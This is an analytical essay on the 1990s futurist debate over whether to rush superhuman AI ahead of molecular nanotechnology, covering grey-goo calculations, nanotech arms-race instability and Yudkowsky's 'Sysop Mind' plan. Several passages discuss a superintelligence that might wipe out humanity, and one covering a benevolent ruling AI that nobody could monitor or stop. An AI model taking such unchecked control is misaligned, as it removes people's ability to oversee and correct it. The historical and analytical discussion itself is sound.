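# Rushing AI, rushing nanotechnology, and the hope that a benevolent winner will hold back its rivals

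## Molecular nanotechnology, superhuman AI and the people who first compared them

In the late 1990s a small circle of futurists argued over whether humanity should first get molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building large objects by placing molecules under programmed control, or an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. Neither existed at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, expected nanotechnology to end in a ruinous "nanowar" and concluded that somebody should build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, before that war could start. His critics thought rushing to build such an AI was at least as dangerous as nanotechnology.

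Yudkowsky's most persistent critic, den Otter (2000), quoted him as conceding a "significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out". Yudkowsky argued that people would have to face that chance sooner or later, and that facing it early left less time for something else to wipe them out first.

### Assemblers and replicators

The nanotechnology that worried him was the idea of K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, he took up the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 proposal to manoeuvre matter atom by atom. In a 1981 paper, Drexler sketched a way to do this by redesigning proteins, which already work as molecular machines in living cells. His popular book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986.

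Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules bump into one another until they react. An assembler, in Drexler's sense, would instead bring a reactive molecular fragment to a chosen place on a workpiece, hold it there until it bonded, and then move on to the next fragment. A replicator is a machine that can make copies of itself from available materials, and Drexler expected that people could design assemblers to do this.

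The copying matters because a single assembler works on such a tiny scale that it would never finish anything large enough to see. But if it first builds a second assembler, and the two build two more, thirty rounds of doubling give about a billion machines. Drexler also described how such machines might get loose and consume the living world. By Foresight's account, the name for that, "gray goo", was a major reason why many scientists would not take him seriously.

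Drexler later gave up the swarms, and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) instead analysed a factory that would turn simple chemicals into finished goods. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) says tiny self-replicating machines are unnecessary and estimates that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. He explains in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, that those products could include the parts of another factory. The later design therefore avoids grey goo, but its factories could still double in number, which is all that an arms manufacturer would need.

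People who agreed that nanotechnology was coming still disagreed about what it would do. In July 2000 the economist Robin Hanson (2000) found that he and another debater, John Clark, meant different things by the word. Clark meant small, portable machines that could make almost anything, anywhere, at almost no cost. Hanson meant only factories with atomic precision, whose owners would still have to work out how to make useful things with them. A sudden war is much easier to imagine with Clark's machines than with Hanson's factories.

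The kind of manufacturing Drexler described has little to do with what companies sell as nanotechnology today. By his account, researchers who were already working on small particles, thin coatings, fibres and transistors noticed that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. The United States launched a multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, and its organisers excluded Drexler's kind of manufacturing entirely. The trade article *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a current product, the Nanofabricator Pro, which deposits extremely thin amounts of material in chosen places so that researchers can develop chips and sensors. The manufacturer has called this atomic-scale manufacturing, but the machine is closer to the equipment in a chip plant. It does not build things molecule by molecule or make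 copies of itself.

### Seed AI, Powers and uploads

The debaters took much of their vocabulary about AI from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, who used the word "singularity" for the upheaval that would follow the creation of greater-than-human minds. In 1998 Hanson tried to clarify the idea by inviting 34 people to comment on it, as he relates in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open email discussion followed. In that discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his case to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for some more years, and that once it exists, people will find further progress harder to understand than any past progress.

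Hanson complained, with some justification, that this amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had strong opinions on how soon and how suddenly that would happen, but they were not part of the concept. When asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff (an abrupt leap to superhuman ability) first. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

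A superintelligence here means an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The debaters called it a "Power" and used "transcend" to mean becoming one. Vinge had listed several routes to superintelligence, including biological improvement of the brain and the internet somehow awakening, but the quarrel over nanotechnology was mainly about two others.

The first was seed AI, an AI meant to improve its own design repeatedly until it is superintelligent. Foresight's news site explained the term in its first post in May 2000 as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. On this plan, the programmers only have to write an AI good enough at programming to take over from them.

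The other was uploading, the proposed transfer of a human mind to a computer. Vinge liked it as an argument because it sidesteps most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible. He also saw that it was limited, since in the most conservative version an upload is the same person running faster. The debaters saw a further drawback, because uploading seemed to need more advanced nanotechnology than a lone person would need to destroy the world. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecasts, which den Otter (1999) quotes, accordingly put nanotechnology first, AI a few years later and uploading decades after that.

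### The Extropians and their quarrel

Most of this took place on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism and counts Yudkowsky, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg among its icons.

The supporters of nanotechnology and the supporters of AI overlapped. When Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he signed himself as a member of the Extropy Institute and a Senior Associate of Foresight. The man most afraid of nanotechnology therefore belonged to the organisation that existed to promote it. According to a later post by the Foresight Institute, its own people had been asking which of the two would come first since their first conference in 1989.

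The critics were not united either. The list member who signed as "den Otter" cared above all about personal survival. In the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) wrote that any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, because a human being can neither predict nor resist it, and recommended leaving for Mars if nanotechnology became dangerous. In another post that day, den Otter (1999) proposed that a small group pool its money and brainpower and upload all its members at the same moment, so that none could get ahead of the others, with AI as the last resort.

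John Marlow, who came to the argument later, ranked the two dangers much as Yudkowsky did but drew the opposite conclusion about which to build (Marlow, 2001). He thought nanotechnology "by far the biggest risk I can see" but wanted it anyway because he thought its benefits were nearly limitless. He opposed building an AI smarter than people because he thought it would bring only disaster.

The main dates run as follows.

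- **1986:** Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and co-founds the Foresight Institute.
- **1989:** Foresight holds its first research conference on nanotechnology, in Palo Alto.
- **1992:** Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*.
- **1993:** Vinge's essay on the singularity lists routes to superhuman intelligence.
- **November 1996:** Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, tells an admirer of the technology that enhanced intelligence would be far more powerful.
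- **September 1998:** Hanson's discussion of Vinge takes place. Yudkowsky (1998) is already arguing with den Otter, and asks why anyone should put off a choice between singularity and extinction that some generation must face.
- **March 1999:** Yudkowsky (1999) urges den Otter to back an AI Power "as fast as possible".
- **March 2000:** The two resume, now over Yudkowsky's plan for a "Sysop Mind", a superintelligence that would stop everyone else from doing harm.
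- **April 2000:** The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) publishes an essay in *Wired* that makes the dangers of nanotechnology and intelligent machines a subject for the general public.
- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky's side acquires an organisation, the Singularity Institute. He had already written, in *The Plan to Singularity*, that he intended to spend his life making that future real.
- **January 2001:** Marlow joins in. Yudkowsky (2001) answers him that nanotechnology first means two risks to survive, and AI first only one.

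### Where the two technologies stood at the end of 2026

Nobody has built an assembler, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone can. The best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, who declared such machines impossible. In the 2015 conversation, Drexler complains that Smalley was attacking an imaginary device that could make anything. A US National Research Council committee that examined the question in 2006 wrote, in a passage Drexler quotes, that matters such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it asked for experiments. Drexler took this as a milestone in the return to realism, but the committee seems to have left the question open.

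The experiments have come slowly. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) describes a preprint by Megan Cowie and colleagues. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a tip fine enough to move single molecules, to bring two-atom units of carbon to a target site and bond them into chains. Making molecules react by positioning them is an assembler's basic operation, but this experiment needed a laboratory full of equipment, none of which could copy itself.

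AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States are using an AI system to operate the microscope. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, arranging 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper took about 900 operations and more than 25 hours, or roughly one operation every 100 seconds. An operator still has to step in at times to repair the tip. Drexler's figure for a single device inside a nanofactory is about 100 million reactions a second, some ten billion times faster, and the factory would need large arrays of such devices. This comparison understates the gap, because sliding molecules around on a surface is easier than bonding them into a solid object.

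In 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might just manage it. The ten years have passed without one. (One of his two interviewers that day was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.)

Nobody has built a superintelligence either, but the competition to build one is open and enormous. An opinion article in the Berliner Zeitung, *Die Welt muss Trump stoppen, eine Superintelligenz zu bauen*, says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have made superintelligence their companies' goal, and quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins". Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power. American strategists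 now routinely plan for superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND that advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase will go.

Estimates of how close superintelligence is vary. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Segal estimates three to five years if present methods keep working, but adds that superintelligence "is not a given". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out that month, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter published on the day Anthropic went public. By early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay calling on the industry to pace itself.

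Yudkowsky has changed sides and now holds that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using present methods. He defended that position in January 2026 in an online debate with More, Vita-More and Sandberg.

### Three claims that the debate runs together

The 1990s argument tends to join several claims together: rushing these technologies is dangerous, but someone will develop them first anyway, so it should be someone good, who will then restrain the others. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the rest are right.

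There was little dispute that hurrying is dangerous. Yudkowsky (2000) began his list of points that he and den Otter agreed on by saying that an AI's motives were a coin flip, and that it might be nice or might wipe everyone out. He still wanted to hurry because he thought waiting was worse. Accepting that haste is dangerous therefore doesn't settle whether to slow down. The danger also doesn't depend on there being a winner, since two careless projects could finish at the same time and both end in disaster.

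den Otter was certain that someone would be first, namely whoever had the best combination of knowledge, wealth, determination and blind luck. But being first amounts to winning only if the lead is large enough to dominate everyone else. Vinge took seriously a "very gentle" route to superhuman intelligence, in which no single party need ever gain such a lead. The leads of late 2026 do not look decisive. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's newest model is level with Anthropic's on one broad index of capability and slightly behind on another. The leads might widen quickly if AI systems begin to speed up the research that produces their successors, which is what believers in seed AI expected.

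Evidence about speed or leads cannot establish that the winner will restrain its rivals, because that depends on what the winner is able and willing to do. Drexler hoped for a well-intentioned "leading force" of human beings. Yudkowsky put his hope in the Sysop Mind, which was to let people do as they pleased so long as they harmed nobody. The later Foresight post answers the complaint that giving humanity powerful technology is like giving loaded guns to children by saying that with AI "We can give them … an adult."

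But a winner might use its lead for its own benefit, or do nothing with it while a rival catches up. den Otter (2000) asked who would monitor the Sysop. Even if the Sysop was benevolent, a simple glitch could change its goals, and by design nobody else would be strong enough to stop it.

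## Why a race to build nanotechnology would be dangerous

Yudkowsky wanted to hurry AI because he feared what nanotechnology would do, and two different disasters could justify that fear. In one, a replicator escapes and consumes the living world. In the other, states that have assemblers, or nearly have them, go to war without any replicator escaping. People often discuss the two together because both depend on the speed of exponential growth.

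### What a day's head start is worth

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his calculation. He estimated that the replicator's parts would total fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. Working at a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as fast as bacteria reproduce in good conditions.

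Ten hours contain 36 of these periods, so the population doubles 36 times and reaches about 69 billion. At a billion atoms each, they would weigh only about a milligram in total, but after a full day the total would be well over a million tonnes.

This is why Drexler thought a lag of one day could be fatal. Suppose two states have identical replicators, but one starts a day later. When it starts, it has a single replicator and its rival has a million tonnes of them.

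The factories that Drexler came to prefer would double more slowly. According to GiveWell's short 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, his book *Nanosystems* proposes production systems that double their capital in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The table gives the leader's advantage at each speed while both sides are still doubling.

| Head start | Doubling every 1,000 seconds | Doubling every 10,000 seconds |
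|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 hours | 69 billion to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 day | about 100 trillion trillion to 1 | 400 to 1 |

So a day still matters a great deal with the slower factories, though an hour hardly does.

The largest of these ratios could never occur, because the leader would run short of materials or energy first. The follower would then keep doubling and close the gap when it reached its own limit, after a delay about as long as the leader's head start. With a one-day lead, the leader would spend most of a day at full strength while its rival had almost nothing.

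### What would slow a runaway replicator

Drexler's bottle eventually runs out of chemicals. Grey goo, which could feed on living things, would have the whole biosphere to eat. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to calculate how fast that could go. ("Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of an ecosystem.)

Living things would suit such a machine because they supply both carbon and fuel, while ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. Freitas put the world's biomass at about five trillion tonnes, 23% of it carbon. He thought the simplest workable replicator might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing stopped them, its descendants would use up all that carbon in about two hours.

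Several things would slow the spread of self-copying machines. The designs Freitas looked at need much more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. The machines would also need about a month to cover the Earth by drifting on the wind from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places. An accident would presumably start in one place, so an attacker who prepared all million places in advance could cover the Earth much faster.

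Freitas relied most on heat as the limit on how fast replicators could convert the Earth's biomass. He assumed that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 megajoules, so too many of them working at once would warm the planet. If they made it hot enough to boil water, they would ruin the biomass they feed on. Holding the warming to about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate scientists would notice immediately, would stretch the conversion to about 20 months. If the replicators instead let the Earth's average temperature reach 27°C, they would hit the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of the biomass, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Freitas concluded that people would have time to respond if they were watching for replicators.

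Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, welcomed Freitas's numbers but was not convinced by his conclusion. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) pointed out that the 20-month case only makes sense if the replicators have to consume the biosphere undetected, and people would presumably notice if New York were destroyed. The seven-month case assumes that the replicators waste a lot of energy. By Freitas's own figures, plants give off only 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. If the replicators gave off 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

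Finney also objected that detecting the goo doesn't stop it. Freitas proposed a defence of about a billion trillion tiny robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone managed to build it. He seems to be right. The heat calculation shows that wasteful machines couldn't destroy the world in two hours, but it doesn't show that the defence could be built in time.

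The defenders would have the least time in a case Freitas called "gray dust", in which the replicators float in the air, run on sunlight, and build themselves using only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Instruments might first detect them when they had reached 1% of the number needed to block out the sun, a little under two days after the first one began copying itself. They would reach the full number about three and a half hours later.

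After that, growth would stop accelerating, because the machines would be shading one another. Freitas thought defenders could then catch up by sweeping the atmosphere with extremely fine nets, with each sweep taking about 24 hours, but the nets would need to be ready. In a follow-up, Finney also doubted that anyone could build a replicator from those four elements alone, since most sizeable designs need others.

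### Why a factory doesn't need wild replicators

A simpler reason not to worry much about grey goo is that nobody needs to build anything like it. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a book for general readers by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, makes this argument. It compares a replicator that can live in the wild to a car that forages for fuel in the forest. Such a car would be harder to design than an ordinary one, cost more and break down more often.

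The book also quotes Merkle, who explained at Foresight's first conference why bacteria are a poor guide to designing replicators. A bacterium has to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds because its surroundings may not supply them. In a factory, where someone supplies the parts, that ability wastes time and energy. The book therefore proposes that designers follow a rule that no replicator should be able to run on anything common in nature. A machine built this way could not survive outdoors, just as a car could not refuel itself from tree sap.

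In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, since the factories in Drexler's later designs stay in place. Neither thinks grey goo is physically impossible, and GiveWell reports that Phoenix expects someone will eventually try to make it. But both believe that it would take deliberate design and that other dangers from nanotechnology are more likely and would arrive earlier.

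This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, but it assumes that engineers follow the rule, which is less certain when they are in a hurry. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from fairly simple replicators that live on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. These would be much easier to design than replicators that eat forests. A team racing a rival might choose a convenient feedstock over a safe one, or start production before testing what else its machines could digest. The result would probably be ruined roads, which is bad but much less serious than the destruction of the biosphere.

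The argument does not address people who want to cause harm. *Unbounding the Future* called abuse the chief danger. It asked whether anyone could keep the peace, and answered with "an apprehensive maybe".

### Why the arms race could turn into a war

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland explained why the peace might fail in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for Foresight's 1997 conference. Cold War strategists had distinguished two kinds of instability. An arms race is unstable if a state gains a real advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a state gains one by moving first. Gubrud argued that nanotechnology would produce both.

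People and money limit the size of today's arsenals. Gubrud first argued that with self-replicating factories, the main limits would be a state's technology and raw materials, and he thought most countries had enough raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. A state with these factories would have to keep choosing not to build weapons that cost almost nothing. He didn't expect this restraint to last, because once one state began to arm, even cautiously, others would notice and do the same.

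The build-up could then be very fast. Gubrud assumed that replicators would copy themselves in perhaps 15 minutes, and that a state that had them could build as many weapons as its materials and energy allowed in as little as a day. Each round of copying that a state missed would cut its forces by about half relative to its rival's. He thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. On those assumptions, a state that reacted 45 minutes late would be outnumbered eight to one and could already have lost.

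Nuclear weapons might not protect a state from a rival with advanced nanotechnology. Missile submarines deter an attack because nobody can find them all, but swarms of tiny sensors could fill the ocean and find anything that large. Insect-sized machines could creep into missile bases and disable the weapons before anyone declared war. Meanwhile, the attacker could dig deep shelters for its whole population in days and build interceptors in almost any number. Gubrud recognized that a threatened state could respond by building more bombs, perhaps millions with nanotechnology. He thought the resulting balance of terror would be far more frightening than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

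Warning time would shrink as well. In the sea and in orbit, the two sides' machines would be mixed together, and as their numbers grew, each would be closer to its nearest enemy. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same instant. The victim's machines could learn of the attack only when a signal reached them, and by then many would be destroyed. Gubrud compared this with the arrival of long-range missiles, which cut the warning of an attack to minutes and helped cause the Cuban crisis of 1962, only thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test.

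All this gives each side reasons to move early. A state that believes it is weaker may start building in secret and, once its rival finds out, feel it has to use its advantage or lose it. A stronger state that sees a competitor catching up may attack while it still can. Gubrud doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead, but he thought the fear that a rival might gain one was the most compelling reason to expect a race.

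This argument is most open to doubt on speed. Gubrud's one-day build-up assumes that a state already has mature replicators, the facilities they need and working weapon designs. He admitted that early systems would be slower and might need vats of special chemicals. *Unbounding the Future* likewise says that a state could go from a working prototype to mass production in days, which leaves open how many years the prototype would take. But this doesn't make the race much safer. If design takes years and production takes days, each state has a strong reason to finish its designs in advance, and its rivals can't count weapons that exist only as design files.

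### How friendly states could end up there

Gubrud's states are already suspicious of one another, but a scenario in chapter 13 of *Unbounding the Future*, also on the Foresight Institute's site, leads to the same outcome without any enemies. In it, Japan, Europe and the United States have been at peace for many years, in formal or informal alliances, but they have begun to quarrel over trade, and the Japanese have stopped inviting foreign researchers to their most promising project.

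That project builds the first machine able to position molecules. Japan announces the results but keeps the methods private, for ordinary commercial reasons. The secrecy achieves little, as a French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and an American project funded by the Department of Defense follows a year later. Both copy Japan's secrecy.

Then military strategists start war-gaming the technology. The more they look, the more ways they find for a state with a technical lead to disarm everyone else safely. They also find defences, but "not in time". Nobody intends to attack, but planners have to worry about what other states could do, whatever those states intend. So friendly states enter an arms race "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". The scenario ends before it is clear whether negotiations or weapons development will finish first.

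The story makes one step in the argument easier to believe, that secrecy can begin as normal business practice. By the time strategists want to know what the other side has, the two sides are no longer in the habit of sharing information. The story's politics are dated, though, and fiction can't show how likely any of this is.

Hurry makes each stage of this worse. States that have had no time to test their weapons can't be sure they could retaliate, and Gubrud thought arsenals that were "untested, secret, and even 'virtual'" would destroy confidence on all sides. Defences suffer most, because they have to be in place beforehand and cover many possible attacks, while an attacker needs only one method that works.

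But slower development isn't always safer, even on Gubrud's account. He thought that if assemblers came early, the world might have time to get used to them while they were still crude. If they came late, AI and other technologies would be more advanced, and the step from the first breakthrough to full-scale deployment might be too quick for anyone to control. His case against a race therefore doesn't settle whether it would be better for assemblers to come sooner or later.

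### The dispute over whether it can work at all

None of this can happen if assemblers are impossible, as Richard Smalley believed. His best-known objections were that an assembler's "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit around a reaction only a few atoms wide, and that the atoms they handled would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) already assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use.

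The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News*, and nobody GiveWell interviewed thought the exchange had settled the matter. Britain's Royal Society said it had "seen no evidence of the possibility" of such machines in peer-reviewed work, but GiveWell notes that the Society's report gave the subject only two pages, which relied on the Smalley exchange, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one chemist. The American review described in the previous section found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but wouldn't rely on them. Smalley may have been right about hard, diamond-like machinery, but he did not show that every kind of programmable molecular factory is impossible.

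Gubrud's own reply doesn't depend on the chemistry. Any production system that runs without people is potentially self-replicating. If AI could replace human workers in mines, factories and command posts, he argued, states would face much the same dilemma with ordinary steel machines, only at a slower pace. Proving that assemblers are impossible would therefore rule out grey goo and 15-minute doublings, but part of the argument about war would remain.

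### Whether nanotechnology would do more good than harm

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to weigh these dangers against everything else the technology might do. They considered its likely effects area by area, without quantifying them.

| Area | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | modest benefit | much of the world is already fairly rich |
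| Environment | very large benefit | cheap solar power and removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military | tentative benefit | nuclear disarmament outweighs rogue states and terrorists |
| Surveillance | unclear | it could catch terrorists or serve tyrants |
| AI | harm, possibly large | faster computers leave less time to make AI safe |
| Space travel | large benefit, not urgent | light, cheap, durable materials |

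Umbrello and Baum set grey goo aside as too unlikely to affect the result. They leaned towards the view that nanotechnology would be a net benefit, mostly because it could help with climate change, but they said that no definitive conclusion was possible and that larger risks from AI or rogue actors could make it a net harm. The climate benefit may also be smaller than it looks. They noted that solar cells were getting steadily cheaper anyway, and the cheaper they get, the less nanotechnology has to add.

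They disagree directly with Gubrud about war. They point out that about 190 countries have never built a nuclear weapon and ten have, and that only two of those ten raced each other without limit. They also expect states to use nanotechnology mainly for precise weapons with small yields, which might let those states give up their nuclear arsenals.

States have shown restraint with nuclear weapons, but those are expensive and difficult to make, and Gubrud's argument is about what happens when weapons become cheap. The hope for disarmament has a similar problem, because a state could also use huge numbers of cheap precision weapons to destroy another state's nuclear missiles in a surprise attack. Whether these weapons calm a rival or terrify it probably depends on how many there are and whether the rival has them too.

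Umbrello and Baum asked whether the world would be better off with nanotechnology, which is a different question from whether states should race to get it. They advise anyone who pursues the research to develop ways of governing it at the same time. Developing them takes time and some openness between rivals, and a race would leave little of either.

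## The argument for building AI first, before nanotechnology arrives

Yudkowsky found Gubrud's account of a nanotechnology war convincing. He concluded that the way to prevent such a war was to build something more intelligent than the people who would fight it, before they had the weapons.

He never wrote the whole argument down as a list. Its parts come from mailing-list quarrels and two long documents, written between March 1999 and June 2001. In order, they run like this:

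1. Nanotechnology is coming, and nobody can stop everyone from developing it.
2. Soon after it arrives there will be a war, which humanity will probably not survive.
3. People could build a superhuman AI before then, if they started now and worked fast.
4. A superhuman AI that cared about people could prevent the war.
5. If nanotechnology came first, it would supply computers so powerful that anyone could build an AI without understanding it, so the AI would probably be a careless one.
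6. Therefore anyone who wants humanity to survive should hurry to build AI.

In 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that if he had to choose between ravenous goo and a Power, he would choose the Power, because it might turn out to be benevolent, while the goo would certainly eat him. He thought this held "almost regardless" of how likely a hostile AI was. By 2001 he was relying on a Friendly AI and believed he knew how to build one, though he has since abandoned that belief.

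### Why he expected a war

In August 1999 den Otter asked how nanotechnology could be as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed and still leave uploading decades away. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, replied that his long dates assumed a world without nanotechnology. He then gave a second timetable, counted from the day nanotechnology arrived. Military replicators would follow in three months and spacecraft in six. Shields against grey goo would take a year, though shields against military replicators would never come. A working lunar colony would take two years and uploading four.

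On this timetable, the weapons arrive before any of the escapes den Otter hoped for. A post to the list that January had already dismissed active shields as "a pipe dream" for the same reason: they might stop assemblers that malfunctioned, but not ones designed as weapons.

Yudkowsky described how the war could start if Zyvex, a company working on nanotechnology, succeeded. The US government would confiscate the technology unless Zyvex could hide it until the company was strong enough to fight the government and win, which he thought unlikely. The government would then conquer the world or keep the secret, and if the secret got out, somebody might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expected it to end "either in a dictatorship or in a nanowar".

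A dictatorship would be dreadful, but people can survive one. By January 2001 he had dropped that possibility and wrote that he could see no way of developing nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war. He argued that attack had beaten defence ever since the intercontinental missile was invented, and that nanotechnology would make the imbalance worse. That would make an attacker hard to stop, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to a war between two sides, because an attacker with a big enough lead might simply win.

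He had been more candid a year earlier in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of what stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably die, and saw "a significant probability" that everyone would. That prediction is frightening enough to act on, but it is much weaker than a claim that extinction is certain.

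Yudkowsky thought that if he tried to stop nanotechnology, he could only discourage the people he had some influence over, who were "probably the best of all evils", while others would carry on. Nobody banned nanotechnology, and it still hasn't arrived. He may yet be right that somebody will build it eventually, but the argument for hurrying depends on when, and the dates were its weakest part.

### The dates he gave

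In a March 1999 message that den Otter quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving at 30% at most, and probably less. He expected nanowar before 2015, but thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to transcend was 2020. If everything went well, "Elisson", the seed AI he was planning, might be ready in 2006, though the war might come as early as 2003.

The AI loses both of those races. Given his own forecasts, Yudkowsky could expect to die if he did nothing, so his plan had to change the outcome.

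He used what he called "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time for this. A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and no other revolutionary technology arrived first and sped it up. *The Plan to Singularity* gave CRNS dates of 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's 1995 guess of 2015, adjusted it for later progress, and got a 50% chance by 2012. He then moved that date up to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments.

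| Forecast | Nanotechnology | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999, most realistic | war before 2015 | 2020 |
| March 1999, earliest | war in 2003 | 2006 |
| 2000, at the current rate | even chance by 2010 or earlier | 2020 |
| 2000, if his plan worked | unchanged | 2010, preferably 2005 |

The plan therefore required AI to arrive ten or more years sooner. Yudkowsky thought this was feasible because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate. He thought uploading was hopeless because the gap was thirty years and development of the equipment was much harder to speed up.

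Yudkowsky announced the plan on 1 January 2000, with a target date of 2010, provided work started soon. Volunteers would write the core of an AI as open-source software, which anyone could use and improve. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and an industry would grow around it as one had around the web. A non-profit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and later for the final project, which would probably run on rented supercomputers. He guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would sustain it for three years.

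Under the plan, success meant having at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't think people were in a position to be "picky, at all" about what kind they got. By April 2001 he had added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. The new Institute planned to use a small private team instead of an open-source industry. In late 2000 it guessed that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

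All these dates have passed without a nanowar, an assembler or a superintelligence. The nanotechnology forecast was the worse miss, because Yudkowsky's first estimate gave the technology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. The plan did say that both technologies might develop at "a more relaxed rate", and that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020 to build a seed AI.

AI now looks much closer than nanotechnology, as he wanted, but nobody had to rush to build it before an imminent war. That is a problem for his argument. If someone had carried out the plan on schedule, they would have built an AI in 2005 or 2010, with whatever understanding of safety existed then, to escape a war that was not about to happen.

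Nobody could have known that in 2000, but Yudkowsky had a rule that should have made him careful. His plan compared possible actions by how much each would change the odds of good and bad futures, and he warned against using this method when its advice was "sensitive to minor fluctuations" in one's picture of the world. A ten-year error in a forecast date is not unusual, and here it is enough to remove the emergency.

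### What to do if nanotechnology came first

The longest section listed in the plan's table of contents is about losing the race. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might have too much of a head start, and he wanted preparations that would still be useful afterwards.

The first was to get some people off the planet. He proposed designing "survival stations" in advance so that they could launch as soon as possible after the breakthrough. The stations would have to keep people alive indefinitely, let them grow into a reasonably sized culture and be out of the line of fire. He put saving the species ahead of saving individuals, himself included, because any survivors would build an AI sooner or later.

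He thought the most effective preparation was for programmers to design a seed AI in advance but not run it until nanotechnology made enormously fast computers possible. The AI would then make up for its stupidity by searching through far more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. By his estimate, Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov examined two. If the same approach worked for general intelligence, the dangerous period would last only from the first assembler to the first nanocomputer.

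He had less hope for his other ideas. One was to boost a volunteer's brain by attaching tiny devices to its neurons, but this needed nanotechnology delicate enough to work inside a living body, and weapons that worked in the open air would be easier to build. Another was to train people, using brain imaging, to notice when they were rationalising. A desperate government might hand power to people with a reputation for being hard to corrupt, though he called this "a fringe probability".

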